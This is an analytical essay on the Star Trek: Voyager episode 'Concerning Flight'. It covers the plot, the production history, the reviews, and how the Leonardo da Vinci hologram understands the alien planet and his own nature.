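# "Concerning Flight": the Leonardo da Vinci Hologram in Star Trek: Voyager

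## The episode and how Leonardo leaves the ship

"Concerning Flight" is the eleventh episode of the fourth season of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an American science fiction television series that ran for seven seasons from 1995. UPN first aired it on 26 November 1997. Joe Menosky wrote the teleplay from a story by himself and the freelance writer Jimmy Diggs, and Jesús Salvador Treviño directed, according to the credits in TrekCore's *Concerning Flight*, part of an unofficial *Star Trek* archive. The guest star, John Rhys-Davies, plays a simulated Leonardo da Vinci who ends up in an alien city and believes he is in America.

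The series follows the crew of the starship Voyager, stranded on the far side of the galaxy, about seventy years' travel from home. Kate Mulgrew plays the captain, Kathryn Janeway, a scientist by training. Chakotay is her first officer. Her security chief, Tuvok, is from the Vulcans, a people who prize logic and distrust emotion. Seven of Nine, who joined the crew that season, grew up as a drone of the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings.

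The crew uses the holodeck for recreation. It is a room that simulates places and people they can touch and talk to. The simulated people are holograms, made of light and force fields and run by a computer program. Most, including Leonardo, are holodeck characters, written to play a part in a story and normally unaware that they are doing so. Janeway visits him in a simulated Florence, where she plays his apprentice and he calls her Catarina.

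The Doctor, Voyager's Emergency Medical Hologram, is a different kind of hologram, one who knows he is a program and works as a member of the crew. A hologram can normally exist only where there are projectors, which on Voyager means the holodeck and sickbay. The Doctor can leave those areas by wearing the ship's only mobile emitter, a small device that projects him wherever he goes.

### The plot

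The episode opens on the holodeck, with Janeway wringing out her hair after she and Leonardo crashed a glider into a river while testing it. Then the ship jolts. Janeway learns that Voyager is under fire and hurries off without ending the program, a detail that other summaries leave out but Green (2004) mentions in *Concerning Flight*, a review for the fan site TrekToday.

The attackers do little damage. They want equipment, and they take it with a transporter, which beams objects and people from one place to another. They get weapons, emergency rations, the mobile emitter and, worst of all, the computer core, the ship's main processor. Voyager loses weapons, navigation and propulsion without the core, and the Doctor cannot leave sickbay without the emitter. The crew needs up to ten days to trace the goods to a planet with a busy trade in technology, according to Ex Astris Scientia's *Star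 Trek Voyager (VOY) Season 4 Reviews*.

Janeway and Tuvok go down in local dress. Tuvok detects Starfleet equipment nearby, which turns out to be the emitter, worn by Leonardo. Leonardo is delighted to see Janeway, his apprentice. He tells her about his new patron, a "prince" who has given him a workshop and whatever else he needs, and he leads the two officers to a room full of stolen goods. Chakotay, meanwhile, questions a trader who has bought some of the loot and learns that a man named Tau robs passing ships and sells what he takes. Tau is Leonardo's prince, and Leonardo brings Janeway to one of Tau's parties, where she poses as a buyer looking for a computer. Tau offers her the computer core from her own ship.

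Accounts of what follows differ on the order of events. In the synopsis from StarTrek.com, the franchise's official site, which TrekCore reprints, Tuvok takes maps of the region back to Voyager, and he and Seven of Nine use them to find the storage facility that holds the core. A force field around the facility blocks the transporter, so Janeway has to get inside and set off a power surge to give the transporter a signal strong enough to lock on to. Tau overhears her discussing this with the crew and points a weapon at her, but Leonardo knocks him out. Janeway and Leonardo then go to the facility, find the core and trigger the surge, and Voyager beams the core aboard.

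They mean to leave with it, but an armed guard arrives first. A shot passes through Leonardo without hurting him, and Janeway rigs a transporter to carry them both into the hills. There he demands an explanation, and she answers with a comparison to a sparrow. A new version of the glider is nearby. They launch it as Tau's men open fire, and Voyager picks up Janeway, Leonardo and the glider in mid-air.

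In TrekToday's *Retro Review*, Tau instead catches Janeway when she is already at the equipment and trying to set the overload. Green and the official synopsis agree that Tau finds her earlier, and that order is better supported. According to the *Retro Review*, Tau takes Janeway's comm badge, the communicator pinned to her clothes, so she cannot call for help, and the flight brings her within reach of the ship's transporter.

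Back on Voyager, the Doctor has his emitter again. Janeway finds Leonardo on the holodeck planning to leave for France, where he hopes to repeat his successes in the New World.

### From the holodeck to the emitter

For Leonardo to walk around a city, his program has to leave the ship, and someone has to load it into a device that can project him. The program is stored in the ship's computer, so the thieves take it when they steal the core. They also steal the emitter in the same raid. In the official synopsis, the program "somehow" ends up in the emitter, with no mention of who put it there or why.

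Janeway's hurried exit is at most a hint about how Leonardo left the ship. She never ended the program, so he was presumably still running when the raiders struck. In dialogue quoted in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* review, his last memory of Italy is of packing for a journey to France, which would fit a simulation that continued after its only visitor had left. But neither Green nor the synopsis connects the open program with the transfer, and a thief could have used a saved copy in the core just as well.

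That leaves Tau, who has both the program and the emitter. The m0vie blog's reviewer assumes that Tau downloaded the program, and finds it absurd that he would know how. His motive is no clearer. A dealer in machinery might have a use for an inventor, and Leonardo's maps are good enough to impress Tuvok, but the reviewer at Ex Astris Scientia calls it a mystery that Tau kept the program running at all, and can only guess that he was interested in alien cultures. A viewer posting as mordax in *Star Trek* (2017), a rewatch thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, wonders why Tau lets an artificial being he owns run around loose. The question is fair, because Tau sells valuable technology for a living and yet leaves the emitter on Leonardo's arm.

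So Leonardo is stolen and then switched on, rather than escaping. *Concerning Flight (VOY)*, an episode of SQPN's podcast *The Secrets of Star Trek*, compares him with Moriarty, the Sherlock Holmes villain whose hologram tries to get off the holodeck in the earlier series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The comparison is natural, but Moriarty knows what he is and schemes to get out, while Leonardo was only planning to go to France.

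### How the script came about

The vagueness about the transfer is odd, because the writers argued at length about how Leonardo should leave the ship. Diggs's original pitch was about the Doctor's emitter and a character who gets away with it, and did not include Leonardo. Co-executive producer Brannon Braga heard the pitch and saw a chance to give Leonardo an adventure away from Voyager. Braga had written the character's first appearance with Menosky but received no credit on this episode, according to TrekCore's production notes. The working title was "Da Vinci's Day Out", a phrase Menosky later used to describe what the staff had instead of a real story.

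Menosky described what happened next in an interview with *Cinefantastique*, quoted on the m0vie blog. While the staff were plotting the episode together, somebody asked how Leonardo gets off the ship. Menosky replied that it didn't matter, because a page of technical dialogue, or even two lines, would cover it and the adventure could start. Everyone else disagreed, so the staff worked out an elaborate theft to get the emitter off the ship. Menosky thought the theft took over the script and sent the rest of it in the wrong direction. He described this as "The tech tail wags the Trek dog" and said he hated the episode, although he had written it.

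This account comes from the side that lost the argument, and the finished episode only partly supports it. The raid, the search for the core and the power surge take up much of the story, but they all serve to explain how the hardware leaves Voyager. The explanation of how Leonardo gets into the hardware is about as short as Menosky wanted. Two lines of dialogue might not have pleased the audience more, since most complaints about the plot are that it makes too little sense, and few are that it explains too much.

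Menosky was happy with one part of the episode, Leonardo's interpretation of the alien planet. He knew late fifteenth-century Italy well, and he made sure that Leonardo understands the planet as a man of that time would.

The production team wanted the flight to be a high point, but geography made this difficult. Treviño, whose recollections appear in the *Star Trek* thread, needed a hilltop near Los Angeles that the crew could reach by car with the cameras and a purpose-built glider. He then had to make two actors appear to take off and stay in the air. The team created wide views of the alien city by laying its buildings over footage of the Santa Monica hills.

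Leonardo had first appeared in "Scorpion", the two-part story that closed the third season and opened the fourth, where Janeway finds him in his workshop building a mechanical arm. The workshop appeared in the background of several later episodes, which may be why he seems to have been in the series more than he was. Mulgrew has recalled three or four episodes with him, but the m0vie blog's reviewer counts two.

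By her own account, Mulgrew had the idea of giving Leonardo to Janeway, while Braga is credited with the idea of using him in this story. The m0vie blog's reviewer quotes two explanations she has given for the choice. In one, she believed viewers would like to see Janeway get away from science, the great love of her life, and try to join it to art. In the other, which comes from *The Star Trek: Voyager Companion*, she described a weakness in Janeway, who sometimes could not use her imagination as an artist would. Janeway went to Leonardo, who was both artist and scientist, for something like lessons in philosophy. Mulgrew regarded the glider flight as the result of those lessons, his gift to Janeway of "emotional flight and freedom". On that reading, the whole friendship was leading up to the glider flight, even though it is the hardest scene to believe.

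### Reception

Reviewers mostly agree about the two leads but disagree about how far good acting can make up for a weak plot. Green calls the episode a gem, praises Rhys-Davies for a wonderful performance, and welcomes a Janeway with a sense of humour and wonder after the harsher captain of other episodes. The TrekToday *Retro Review* ranks it among the reviewer's favourites of the season. The m0vie blog's reviewer dismisses the plot as complete nonsense but enjoys the episode as a showcase for Mulgrew's comic side and for a guest star who saw how absurd the script was and played up to it.

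Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer gives the episode three points out of ten. The main objection is that Janeway could have beamed Leonardo up as soon as she met him, which would at least have recovered the emitter. Instead, while Voyager is crippled, she spends the mission attending to his troubles, and Tau, the supposed villain, gets a single conversation with her. The reviewer thinks the theft and Leonardo's difficulties would have been more believable in separate stories. The m0vie blog's reviewer cannot see why, at the climax, Voyager does not collect Janeway and Leonardo together with the core. In the official synopsis, the guard who bursts in explains this, but the reviewer is probably right that the writers needed the pair on the ground so that they could fly.

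Several people have found little suspense in the episode. Scott, the host of the podcast *Random Trek*, and the novelist Dan Moren discussed its surprising lack of tension or stakes in The Incomparable's *"Concerning Flight" (VOY) with Dan Moren* (2019). Mordax could not tell how losing the core harms the crew, since the ship seems to carry on, only more slowly. The m0vie blog's reviewer concedes the point but considers the episode's lightness part of its charm. That lightness may also make the episode easy to forget. Another viewer in the MetaFilter thread, watching the series for the fourth time, had no memory of it. When Tor.com rewatched the season, the post on this episode drew 32 comments, the second-lowest figure in *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Fourth Season Overview* (2021).

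The three hosts of *The Secrets of Star Trek*, Dom Bettinelli, Jimmy Akin and Fr. Jason Tyler, agreed that the episode was middling and that only Rhys-Davies saved it. SQPN's summary lists the plot holes they found, including a ship that crosses space for ten days with hardly any of its crucial systems working, and a computer core with no backup, encryption or password. The missing password would explain how Tau's people gained access to Leonardo.

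## What Leonardo believes about himself and the planet

### A Renaissance account of an alien city

Leonardo remembers nothing between packing for France and finding himself on the planet. When Janeway asks how he got there, he guesses, in a line quoted by the m0vie blog, that Spanish sailors knocked him out as he left his workshop, took him to a galleon at Genoa and shipped him across the Atlantic. The guess is reasonable because it accounts for the missing time and the strange country, and Spanish sailors were the most likely to be making that voyage. Its weak point is that he would have had to stay unconscious for weeks, since Columbus took about five to cross from the Canary Islands in 1492.

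Once Leonardo decides he is in America, he interprets everything else to fit that belief, so he takes the alien inhabitants for Americans. IMDb user vsek finds it silly that the aliens don't bother him. Another user, XweAponX, remembers him saying that the peoples of undiscovered lands are monstrous and wonderful, which suggests that he has noticed their faces and half expected them to look strange.

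A real Italian of the period might well have expected them. The historian Peter Mancall writes in *Columbus believed he would find ‘blemmyes’ and ‘sciapods’* that for centuries educated Europeans believed "monstrous races" lived in distant countries. Blemmyes had their faces in their chests, and sciapods had a single leg with a giant foot. Columbus reported that he had found no monsters, but the printer of an Italian verse account of his voyage illustrated it with a sciapod and a blemmye. Leonardo himself owned a copy of John Mandeville's travels, the book that probably did most to spread such stories, so he had certainly met the idea, whether or not he believed it.

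He treats the technology the same way. According to TrekToday's *Retro Review*, he fires a phaser, a Starfleet beam weapon, in his workshop and assumes he is making lightning. According to XweAponX, when Janeway and Tuvok run into him, he is buying a plasma shunt from Voyager to make mercury run in three directions. He compares an industrial site to the veins and arteries of a great animal, and approves of it because he thinks builders should take nature as their guide.

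At the storage facility, Leonardo hears Voyager's computer core speak in a woman's voice and concludes that a mechanical woman lives inside it. This is the closest he comes to the truth about any of the machines, because the computer is artificial and does talk like a person. The real Leonardo could have imagined something similar, since his drawings from the 1490s include what looks like a design for a mechanical knight.

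Leonardo is right that Vulcan is a place on Earth. He asks Tuvok, whose home planet has the same name, whether he has ever been there. As Green explains, Leonardo means an island off Sicily, which Italians call Vulcano after the Roman god of fire. The *Retro Review* enjoys the scene because Tuvok, who doubts Leonardo's usefulness, is the one who doesn't know his geography. Tuvok is passing for a Scandinavian at the time, and SQPN calls him the least plausible Scandinavian on the ship. Leonardo starts drawing Tuvok's pointed ears but still believes he is in America.

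### The shot

All of these explanations are about the place, and in all of them Leonardo is still a man of flesh and blood, far from home. Then the guard at the storage facility shoots him, and the shot passes through him. He tells Janeway that he was shot and is still alive, and that such things are not possible. In the hills, in lines quoted in the MetaFilter thread, he says he has seen objects disappear and lightning pass through him. He asks, "are we spirits?" and then whether he is dead. According to the *Retro Review*, he also guesses that he might be in Purgatory, where Catholics believe souls are purified before they enter heaven.

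The question follows from what he already believes. He has been calling the beam lightning, and lightning that strikes a man ought to kill him. He could doubt either that the beam is lightning or that he is an ordinary living man. He doubts the second, which is the more drastic choice but also the better one. People have imagined spirits in roughly this way, as figures they can see and talk to but that a weapon passes through, and this is also a fair description of a hologram. He also includes Janeway, presumably because she vanished and reappeared along with him, but he is wrong about her because she has a body.

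Green expected Leonardo to get much more excited about the phaser and the transporter. His alarm does pass quickly. Janeway answers him by comparing him to a sparrow, and he accepts that some realities may be beyond his comprehension. His plans for France in the last scene show that he still believes he voyaged to America.

### Two readings of his ignorance

Mordax attributes Leonardo's mistakes to a limit in the program. Leonardo can't fully process what is happening because he sees it through the events in his programming and doesn't adjust to his real situation. Mordax contrasts him with the Doctor, who knows that he is a hologram. In *Mostly Unmemorable Star Trek*, the blogger wlswarts (2012) similarly finds that Leonardo seems far less aware because he never makes the leap from his own time to the twenty-fourth century. If they are right, more evidence would not help Leonardo, because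 he would take each new fact as another marvel of the New World.

TrekCore also carries Menosky's remark that Leonardo talks as an Italian of the late fifteenth century would. This suggests a different reading, in which Leonardo is wrong for the same reasons any intelligent man of about 1490 would be. He has never heard of beam weapons, computers or starships, so lightning and America are the best explanations he has, but he could learn better if somebody taught him.

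Menosky's remark doesn't settle the matter, because he was explaining how he chose the lines rather than how the program works. Both readings can also be true of the same line, since a program that perfectly imitated a Renaissance man would make the same mistakes he would. The readings differ only on what Leonardo would do if he saw more evidence or someone explained his mistake to him.

Most scenes fit either reading, including the details of the Spanish sailors, the lightning and the American faces. Leonardo's taking "Vulcan" to mean the island fits both too, since a program whose data contained only that Vulcan would make the same connection, and so would an Italian who knew his own coast.

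Some of Leonardo's behavior counts against a strong version of mordax's reading, in which he can't adjust at all. He learns new facts on the planet and uses them. He draws accurate maps of the local geography, which Janeway's Florence program could hardly have contained. His new glider flies, whereas the old one crashed. XweAponX points out that he has no trouble dealing with his patron or with crooked merchants. If the program has a block, it keeps him from recognizing what sort of place he is in and what sort of thing he is.

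The shooting also counts against that narrower claim. A program that kept him from doubting his nature could have had him decide that the guard missed, or that God had saved him. Instead he notices that the facts don't fit and wonders whether he is alive. But spirits and Purgatory are Renaissance ideas, so a weaker version of the first reading is still possible. In that version, he can discover that he is wrong about himself but can describe the error only in the terms he was programmed with.

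The mechanical woman is some evidence for the first reading. Shortly before the guard fires, Leonardo meets a machine that talks like a person. He doesn't apply that idea to himself, though it would bring him closer to the truth than spirits do. A program that hid his nature from him would explain this, but so would an ordinary belief that he is human. He remembers a childhood, and few people who met a talking machine would conclude that they were one.

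He might have had other clues before Janeway arrived. Wlswarts doubts that a hologram could spend ten days on his own without ever losing contact with his emitter. If somebody had taken it, he would presumably have vanished until it was put back. He would then have noticed only another gap in his memory, like the one he blames on the Spanish.

No scene clearly settles which of the two readings is right. Janeway could have tested them by telling Leonardo what he is, showing him proof and seeing whether he could follow it, but she doesn't try. Mordax suspects that the writers themselves had not worked out how Leonardo differs from the Doctor. That seems likely, since the scenes easily fit both readings.

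### How faithful the copy is

Menosky's reading depends on the hologram being an accurate copy of the real Leonardo, because a poor copy's mistakes wouldn't show how a man of his time would think.

Tuvok vouches for the hologram's accuracy while warning Janeway not to rely on a program that was never meant to run outside the holodeck. He says it reproduces the entire range of Leonardo's behaviour, "his genius and his notorious unreliability". When Janeway accuses Leonardo of giving up again, she names three works he left unfinished: the *Adoration*, the great bronze horse in Milan and the *Battle of Anghiari*. She adds that he never published his notebooks. All of this is true of the real Leonardo, so the hologram is accurate on this trait. But the trait is easy to copy, because abandoned commissions are documented in contracts and complaints.

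Mordax asks how anybody could know the rest. Too little material survives to show what a historical figure was like, and whoever fills the gaps will be tempted to add what they want to find. So this is the Leonardo Janeway would like as a friend. Mordax compares him with Leah Brahms in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer in that series, creates a hologram of Brahms, a living engineer he has never met, and the computer adjusts her attitude until the two are close to a romance. When the real Brahms appears in a later episode, she is married and not really his type.

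The comparison shows how such a copy can go wrong without its user noticing. La Forge finds out only because the original person arrives. Leonardo died in 1519, so no one would expect him to appear, though *Star Trek* has a possible exception. In "Requiem for Methuselah", an episode of the original 1960s series, Captain Kirk meets Flint, an immortal who claims to have been Leonardo. Janeway mentions Kirk's story and calls the evidence "less than conclusive". According to wlswarts, devoted fans had already complained when the hologram first appeared that he looked nothing like Flint. Memory Beta, a wiki for *Star Trek* material outside the official continuity, describes the hologram as based on either Flint or the real Leonardo.

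Green wanted more of the manic genius who secretly dissected corpses against Church law and loved to look at handsome young men. She jokes that Janeway probably left out that last detail to keep him kissing her hand. The *Retro Review* also regrets the absence of the designer of deadly weapons, and calls the hologram a "history textbook" Leonardo.

The evidence for this complaint is mixed. The Church had no general ban on dissection, and Leonardo did some of his at a hospital in Florence, so the story that he was an outlaw anatomist is also partly legend. The claim about young men has better support. In 1476 an anonymous accuser named Leonardo in a sodomy case, which the court dismissed. Nothing in the episode hints at that side of his life.

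### The dates and the great bird

The program is also vague about when it is set. Memory Beta places Janeway's workshop in fifteenth-century Florence, which agrees with the period Menosky named but not with most of the historical dates.

| In the episode | In the historical record | Late fifteenth century? |
|---|---|---|
| The *Adoration* | Monks near Florence ordered it in 1481, and Leonardo left it when he moved to Milan in about 1482 | Yes |
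| The bronze horse | Leonardo showed a full-size clay model in 1493, and the duke sent the bronze away for cannon in 1494 | Yes |
| The *Battle of Anghiari* | Florence commissioned it in 1503, and Leonardo abandoned it in 1506 | No |
| The name "America" | It first appeared in print in 1507, on a map by Martin Waldseemüller | No |
| The move to France | Leonardo went in 1516, from Rome | No |

The best date for the hologram's Leonardo is the winter of 1507 to 1508. Leonardo spent much of it in Florence and had already stopped work on *Anghiari*. The name "America" was a few months old, though it would have had to spread quickly for him to know it. He was 55, close to Rhys-Davies's age of 53. Even with this date, the journey to France comes about eight years too early and starts from the wrong city.

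This barely weakens Menosky's claim about how Leonardo thinks, because an Italian of 1507 had much the same ideas about lightning, spirits and far countries as an Italian of 1495. It is a bigger problem for Tuvok's claim that the program is complete, because the real Leonardo was never in Florence with all of these things in his past or among his belongings. The hologram combines Leonardo's whole career in one man, which fits the *Retro Review*'s remark about textbooks.

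He calls his glider a "great bird" and promises that it will bring glory to its nest. This comes from the same later period, as the real Leonardo wrote almost the same sentence in his notebook on the flight of birds in about 1505. The m0vie blog's reviewer takes the phrase as a nod to *Star Trek*'s creator, Gene Roddenberry, whose nickname was the Great Bird, and it may be that too.

Towards the end of the episode, Leonardo tells Janeway his oldest memory, of a great bird that perched on his bed with its feathers open, as if to summon him. This is based on another of Leonardo's notes, from about 1505, in which he recalled that a kite came to him in his cradle, opened his mouth with its tail and struck him several times inside the lips. Sigmund Freud based an essay on that note in 1910, using a translation that turned the kite into a vulture, and found in it both Leonardo's homosexuality and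 his attachment to his mother. The episode leaves out what the bird did with its tail, which is a better example of tidying than any that Green gives. The omission was probably deliberate, since Janeway tells Tuvok that Freud thought Leonardo had a problem with his mother.

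## How Janeway deals with him

Janeway knows that Leonardo is a hologram, but she never tells him. On the holodeck, explaining the game would end it. She plays Catarina, calls him Maestro and drops Italian words into her conversation, according to a fan encyclopedia's entry, *Leonardo da Vinci (hologram)*. She hides her rank and her century from him but brings him real problems, and he is her adviser and a refuge in times of stress. In "Scorpion", when she was unsure how to approach an alliance with the Borg, he told her that everything is a matter of interpretation, and that with some creativity she could turn the situation to her advantage.

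After the glider crashes in public, a stranger jeers at "a bird who cannot fly", and Leonardo decides to leave Florence. The IMDb user Tweekums describes how Janeway tries to talk him out of it. Her reproach about his unfinished works would suit this moment, though the m0vie blog's reviewer quotes it without placing it in the story. She is blunt for an apprentice, and ends by asking him why he gave those works up. Vsek, another IMDb user, sees a fair lesson here about not giving up but calls it pointless because only a holodeck character learns it. Leonardo does learn it, however, and the next glider he builds flies.

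### In America

On the planet, Janeway's role as Catarina becomes a disguise as well as a game. She asks Leonardo how he got there, and he tells her about the Spanish sailors. She doesn't correct him, probably because she needs his access to Tau, who robbed her ship and runs the city where she is undercover. Leonardo works for Tau and talks freely, and as his apprentice she can follow him into storerooms and parties. He gives her this access because he is pleased to see her.

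Saying nothing about America is a mild deception. XweAponX's summary suggests a stronger one, since it calls Voyager the "Portuguese Ship" that picks the two of them up. If Janeway described the ship to Leonardo that way, she was adding to his mistake as well as failing to correct it.

Tuvok has less patience with all this. In one scene he pauses the program for an aside with Janeway, which the m0vie blog's reviewer counts among the episode's small comic pleasures. The reviewer doesn't say which lines belong to the aside, but they probably include Tuvok's warning about using the program outside the holodeck. In it he calls Leonardo a program and Janeway's "childhood hero", which he could hardly say with Leonardo listening. Janeway defends her affection by saying that Leonardo "was a renaissance man", whom people have reinterpreted and fantasized about throughout history. Her defense describes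 the historical Leonardo and doesn't answer Tuvok's doubt about the software.

The pause also shows that the officers can freeze Leonardo whenever they like. They could then take the emitter off his arm and carry it back to the Doctor. Janeway needs him awake for his maps and his introduction to Tau. She also asks his permission to take him home, though she doesn't need it.

### The return to "Europe"

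Leonardo is reluctant to leave. Tau's "flamboyant power", as theLogBook.com's episode guide calls it, has won him over, and Janeway has to convince him that her aims are nobler than his patron's. According to *Leonardo da Vinci (hologram)*, she persuades him by saying that his presence in "Europe" is important and that she needs his help. The IMDb user nytehawq complains that Janeway spends half the show trying to persuade him while explaining the technology around them.

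Janeway does need help, and Leonardo understands that correctly. The other reason is true only of the historical Leonardo, because the hologram's Europe is a holodeck program and nobody in it misses him when it isn't running. Janeway would miss him, and the Doctor needs the emitter, but she could hardly explain either without explaining everything else. So Leonardo agrees to go home without knowing that he will lose the emitter, which lets him walk around outside.

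The claim about nobler aims is more convincing, since Janeway is recovering stolen property from a thief. Her case would be stronger if, as the encyclopedia entry says, Tau used Leonardo to develop weapons and sold them to the highest bidder, but that account is doubtful. The passage is flagged "citation needed", Memory Beta mentions only "several devices", and the *Retro Review* criticizes the episode for showing so little of Leonardo the weapons designer, which suggests that he doesn't spend it designing weapons.

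She then takes him into danger, which the two of them understand differently. When Leonardo knocks out Tau to protect her, he believes he is risking his life. Janeway knows that a weapon is unlikely to hurt him, though it could destroy the emitter. After the guard's shot passes through him, she rigs the transporter and tells him to step close because they are going for a ride. He says he doesn't understand. With a guard shooting at them, she has time only to answer "Trust me," and he does.

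### The sparrow

In the hills, Leonardo asks Janeway whether they are spirits and whether he is dead. The IMDb user planktonrules wonders why she stops to talk during an escape instead of waiting until they are on the ship. One possible reason is that she will soon need Leonardo's help with a glider, and he thinks he may be dead. Another is that if she waited, she would have to explain the ship as well, or switch him off before he saw it.

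She answers neither of his questions. Instead she asks what his world would be like if he were a sparrow. The conversation, which both IMDb's quotations page and the MetaFilter thread reproduce, amounts to this argument:

1. A sparrow has a world of its own. Leonardo would live in an elm, hunt insects, gather straw for his nest and sing for a companion in spring.
2. He would know nothing of Florentine politics, cutting marble or mathematics.
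3. Better teaching would not help, because his mind would be too small. Aristotle could perch on the branch and lecture until he fell off from exhaustion.
4. So there are truths that some minds cannot grasp, however good the teacher.
5. A man's mind may have limits too, and there may be realities beyond them. Leonardo says he would be a fool not to accept that.

Janeway gets Leonardo to supply most of the argument himself. He comes up with the elm and Aristotle, and she never has to state the fourth step. The argument is good as far as it goes. Anyone who agrees that a bird's understanding has limits, and that people are a kind of animal, has little reason to think human understanding is unlimited.

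But Leonardo asked specifically about what happened at the storage facility. To answer him, Janeway would also have to show that this is one of the things he can't understand. She never claims that it is, and her point about sparrows doesn't support it. She could use the same reasoning to dismiss any question, including one about how a clock works.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made a similar comparison in 1989, between the minds of rats, monkeys and people, when he argued that humans may be unable to understand how the brain produces consciousness. He thought this particular problem might be out of reach because we know consciousness by looking inward, which doesn't acquaint us with the brain, and studying the brain never shows us consciousness. Janeway gives no comparable reason for her claim about holograms.

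It isn't clear that Janeway could have explained to Leonardo what he is, but he has just met a talking machine, and the real Leonardo studied the camera obscura, a dark room where light entering through a small hole projects a picture of the outside world onto the wall. Janeway might have told him that he is a picture of that kind, one that people can touch, and that a machine does his thinking. He wouldn't understand the physics of force fields, but most viewers don't either. He might well refuse to believe her or find the news unbearable. Either would be a better reason for keeping quiet than the one she gives.

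Leonardo's limits also differ from a sparrow's. *Voyager* later gave holodeck characters subroutines that keep them unaware of anything outside their story, as Keith R.A. DeCandido explains in his recap of "Spirit Folk" for *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2021). If Leonardo has a similar subroutine, someone put that limit there, and one of Janeway's engineers might be able to remove it. However, "Spirit Folk" came more than two years after "Concerning Flight", so the writers may not have had such a mechanism in mind when they wrote about the sparrow.

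The m0vie blog's reviewer takes Janeway's conclusion for granted. He compares her to the hero of *Doctor Who*, a seemingly harmless visitor who understands the universe more deeply than Leonardo ever could. In the MetaFilter thread, the original poster praises Mulgrew for Janeway's real affection and for how she handles Leonardo's discovery that the shot went through him.

There is a good case for calling it tact. Leonardo is frightened, armed men are after them, and Janeway would have no time to help him cope with the truth. Nothing she says about the sparrow is false. She even hints that there is something he hasn't understood. He decides for himself that he can live with that, and he calms down.

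The case against Janeway is that Leonardo calms down because he stops asking. He first says that he must understand, and a minute later he agrees that perhaps he can't. Janeway is a scientist, and it is hard to imagine her accepting that answer about her own body. It seems fairer to call her response tactful while they are on the hillside, but tact is a weaker excuse once they are safe, when she could return to the question and evidently doesn't. The IMDb user thevacinstaller enjoyed seeing the apprentice nurture her master but would have preferred 45 minutes of the two of them discussing "the truth of reality", and their exchange about the sparrow is about as close as they get to that.

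### What he keeps

Back on the holodeck, Leonardo remembers the planet. He lists flying machines, lightning thrown from people's hands and mechanical women in boxes, and says he must recreate them. He still means to leave for France, but his mood has changed. At first he wanted to escape a failure, but now, as Green puts it, Janeway has reminded him that he always wanted to fly.

Janeway could presumably have restored an earlier version of the program. No reviewer describes her considering it, so she may not have deliberately chosen to leave his memories alone. *The Programmable Other* (2026), by the Jungian counselor Peggy Vermeesch, recounts how she treats the Doctor differently in "Latent Image", an episode from the following season. She has his memories erased after he breaks down over a choice between two equally injured patients. He finds out eighteen months later, and she eventually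 gives them back. The Doctor is the ship's only physician, and his memories had stopped him from working. Janeway loses nothing by letting Leonardo keep his, since they only make him want to build things.

Janeway takes back the emitter. The *Retro Review* regrets that Leonardo doesn't have it long enough to explore Voyager, which would have been another New World to him and might have made Janeway see her own ship differently. Exploring it would also have made it very hard to maintain his belief that he was in America.

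### Leonardo and the crew

Green likes these scenes but is also annoyed by them. In her 2004 review, she wished that Janeway had relationships with live people and hoped she would bring human company next time. She complains more sharply in her *Retro Review*, writing that when Janeway listens to someone as an equal and learns from them, it is usually a hologram. Janeway takes care not to offend Leonardo and adapts her sympathy and reasoning to him. Green remembers Janeway nurturing the younger officers Harry Kim and B'Elanna Torres in much the same way, and thinks that Seven of Nine and the pilot, Tom Paris, now get too little of this care.

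Rank explains some of this. Janeway commands everyone on the ship, whereas Leonardo thinks she is his apprentice and can scold her or kiss her hand. But Green is complaining about a lack of ordinary consideration, and a captain can be considerate to anyone. A better defense of Janeway is that treating Leonardo gently involves leaving him unaware of what he is and what ship he is on. Paris and Seven may get less tact from her, but they know these things.

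Green also admires this patience as a way of commanding. In 2004 she found that Janeway is scientist, philosopher, leader and student in her scenes with Leonardo, and that these roles don't clash. In the later review she argues that Janeway even admires the unreliability Tuvok warns her about, and that she lets Leonardo investigate with her because she sees that good ideas can come from unlikely places. The plot supports this, since his maps help to find the core and his glider gets her off the planet. Still, Green would find the holograms easier to accept if Janeway learned as much about herself through them as Captain Picard and the android Data do through theirs in *The Next Generation*.

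### Sullivan and Moriarty

Janeway treats a later holodeck character much less carefully. In "Fair Haven", from the sixth season, she takes a liking to Michael Sullivan, who owns a pub in a simulated Irish village. According to Vermeesch, she then rewrites him to have a university education, more confidence, a different height, different facial hair and no wife. She leaves him when she catches herself about to correct his snoring, and after a talk with the Doctor she has the computer block her from changing his behavior again. She seems not to have been tempted to rewrite Leonardo, and argues with him about his unreliability instead.

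In "Spirit Folk" the subroutines that keep the villagers unaware break down. The villagers notice the crew changing the weather and turning a woman into a cow, and conclude that their visitors are using magic. The crew tries to repair Sullivan so that he will stop noticing, but fails. He then puts on the Doctor's emitter, and Tuvok beams him to the bridge with it. DeCandido points out that Sullivan, like Leonardo, wonders whether he is in America. This time Janeway gives a partial explanation, telling him that the crew are time travelers from the future. The villagers eventually accept that what they saw was advanced technology.

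The technology is real, but nobody has traveled through time, because the village is on the ship. Vermeesch calls the story a half-truth and thinks it rules out a relationship based on shared knowledge, since Sullivan still doesn't know what he is. Sullivan is still told more than Leonardo is, and he copes with it. This may have been easier for him because his era had stories about time travel. DeCandido spotted H.G. Wells's *The Time Machine* among the books in the episode.

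"Spirit Folk" also supports Green's complaint better than anything in "Concerning Flight". When the villagers capture Paris and Kim, Janeway seems more worried about saving Sullivan, according to TrekCore's *Spirit Folk*. Torres has to remind her that she can reprogram Sullivan but not Paris and Kim.

In *The Next Generation*, La Forge asks the ship's computer for an opponent capable of defeating Data, and it creates a Moriarty who realizes on his own that he is a hologram. In "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), Moriarty demands a way off the holodeck and takes control of the ship to get one. Picard can't give him one, so he tricks Moriarty into a simulation that runs inside a small memory device, where Moriarty believes he has left the ship and is free to explore the galaxy.

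Moriarty is a problem for the sparrow argument. He is a Victorian character who learns that he is a program and understands it well enough to bargain over it, so at least one mind from an earlier century can grasp the fact. The computer made him unusually clever, enough to beat an android, but Leonardo is supposed to be a genius too. Picard also has a better excuse for the deception than Janeway does, since Moriarty was holding his ship hostage and Leonardo had only asked for an explanation. Yet both holograms end up in simulations they take for the real world. Moriarty believes he has escaped into it, while Leonardo believes it is his home.

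## Whether the episode treats him as a person

Voyager has one mobile emitter and two holograms who could use it, so the Doctor is stuck in sickbay while Leonardo walks around an alien city. At the end, the Doctor can go where he likes again and Leonardo is back on the holodeck.

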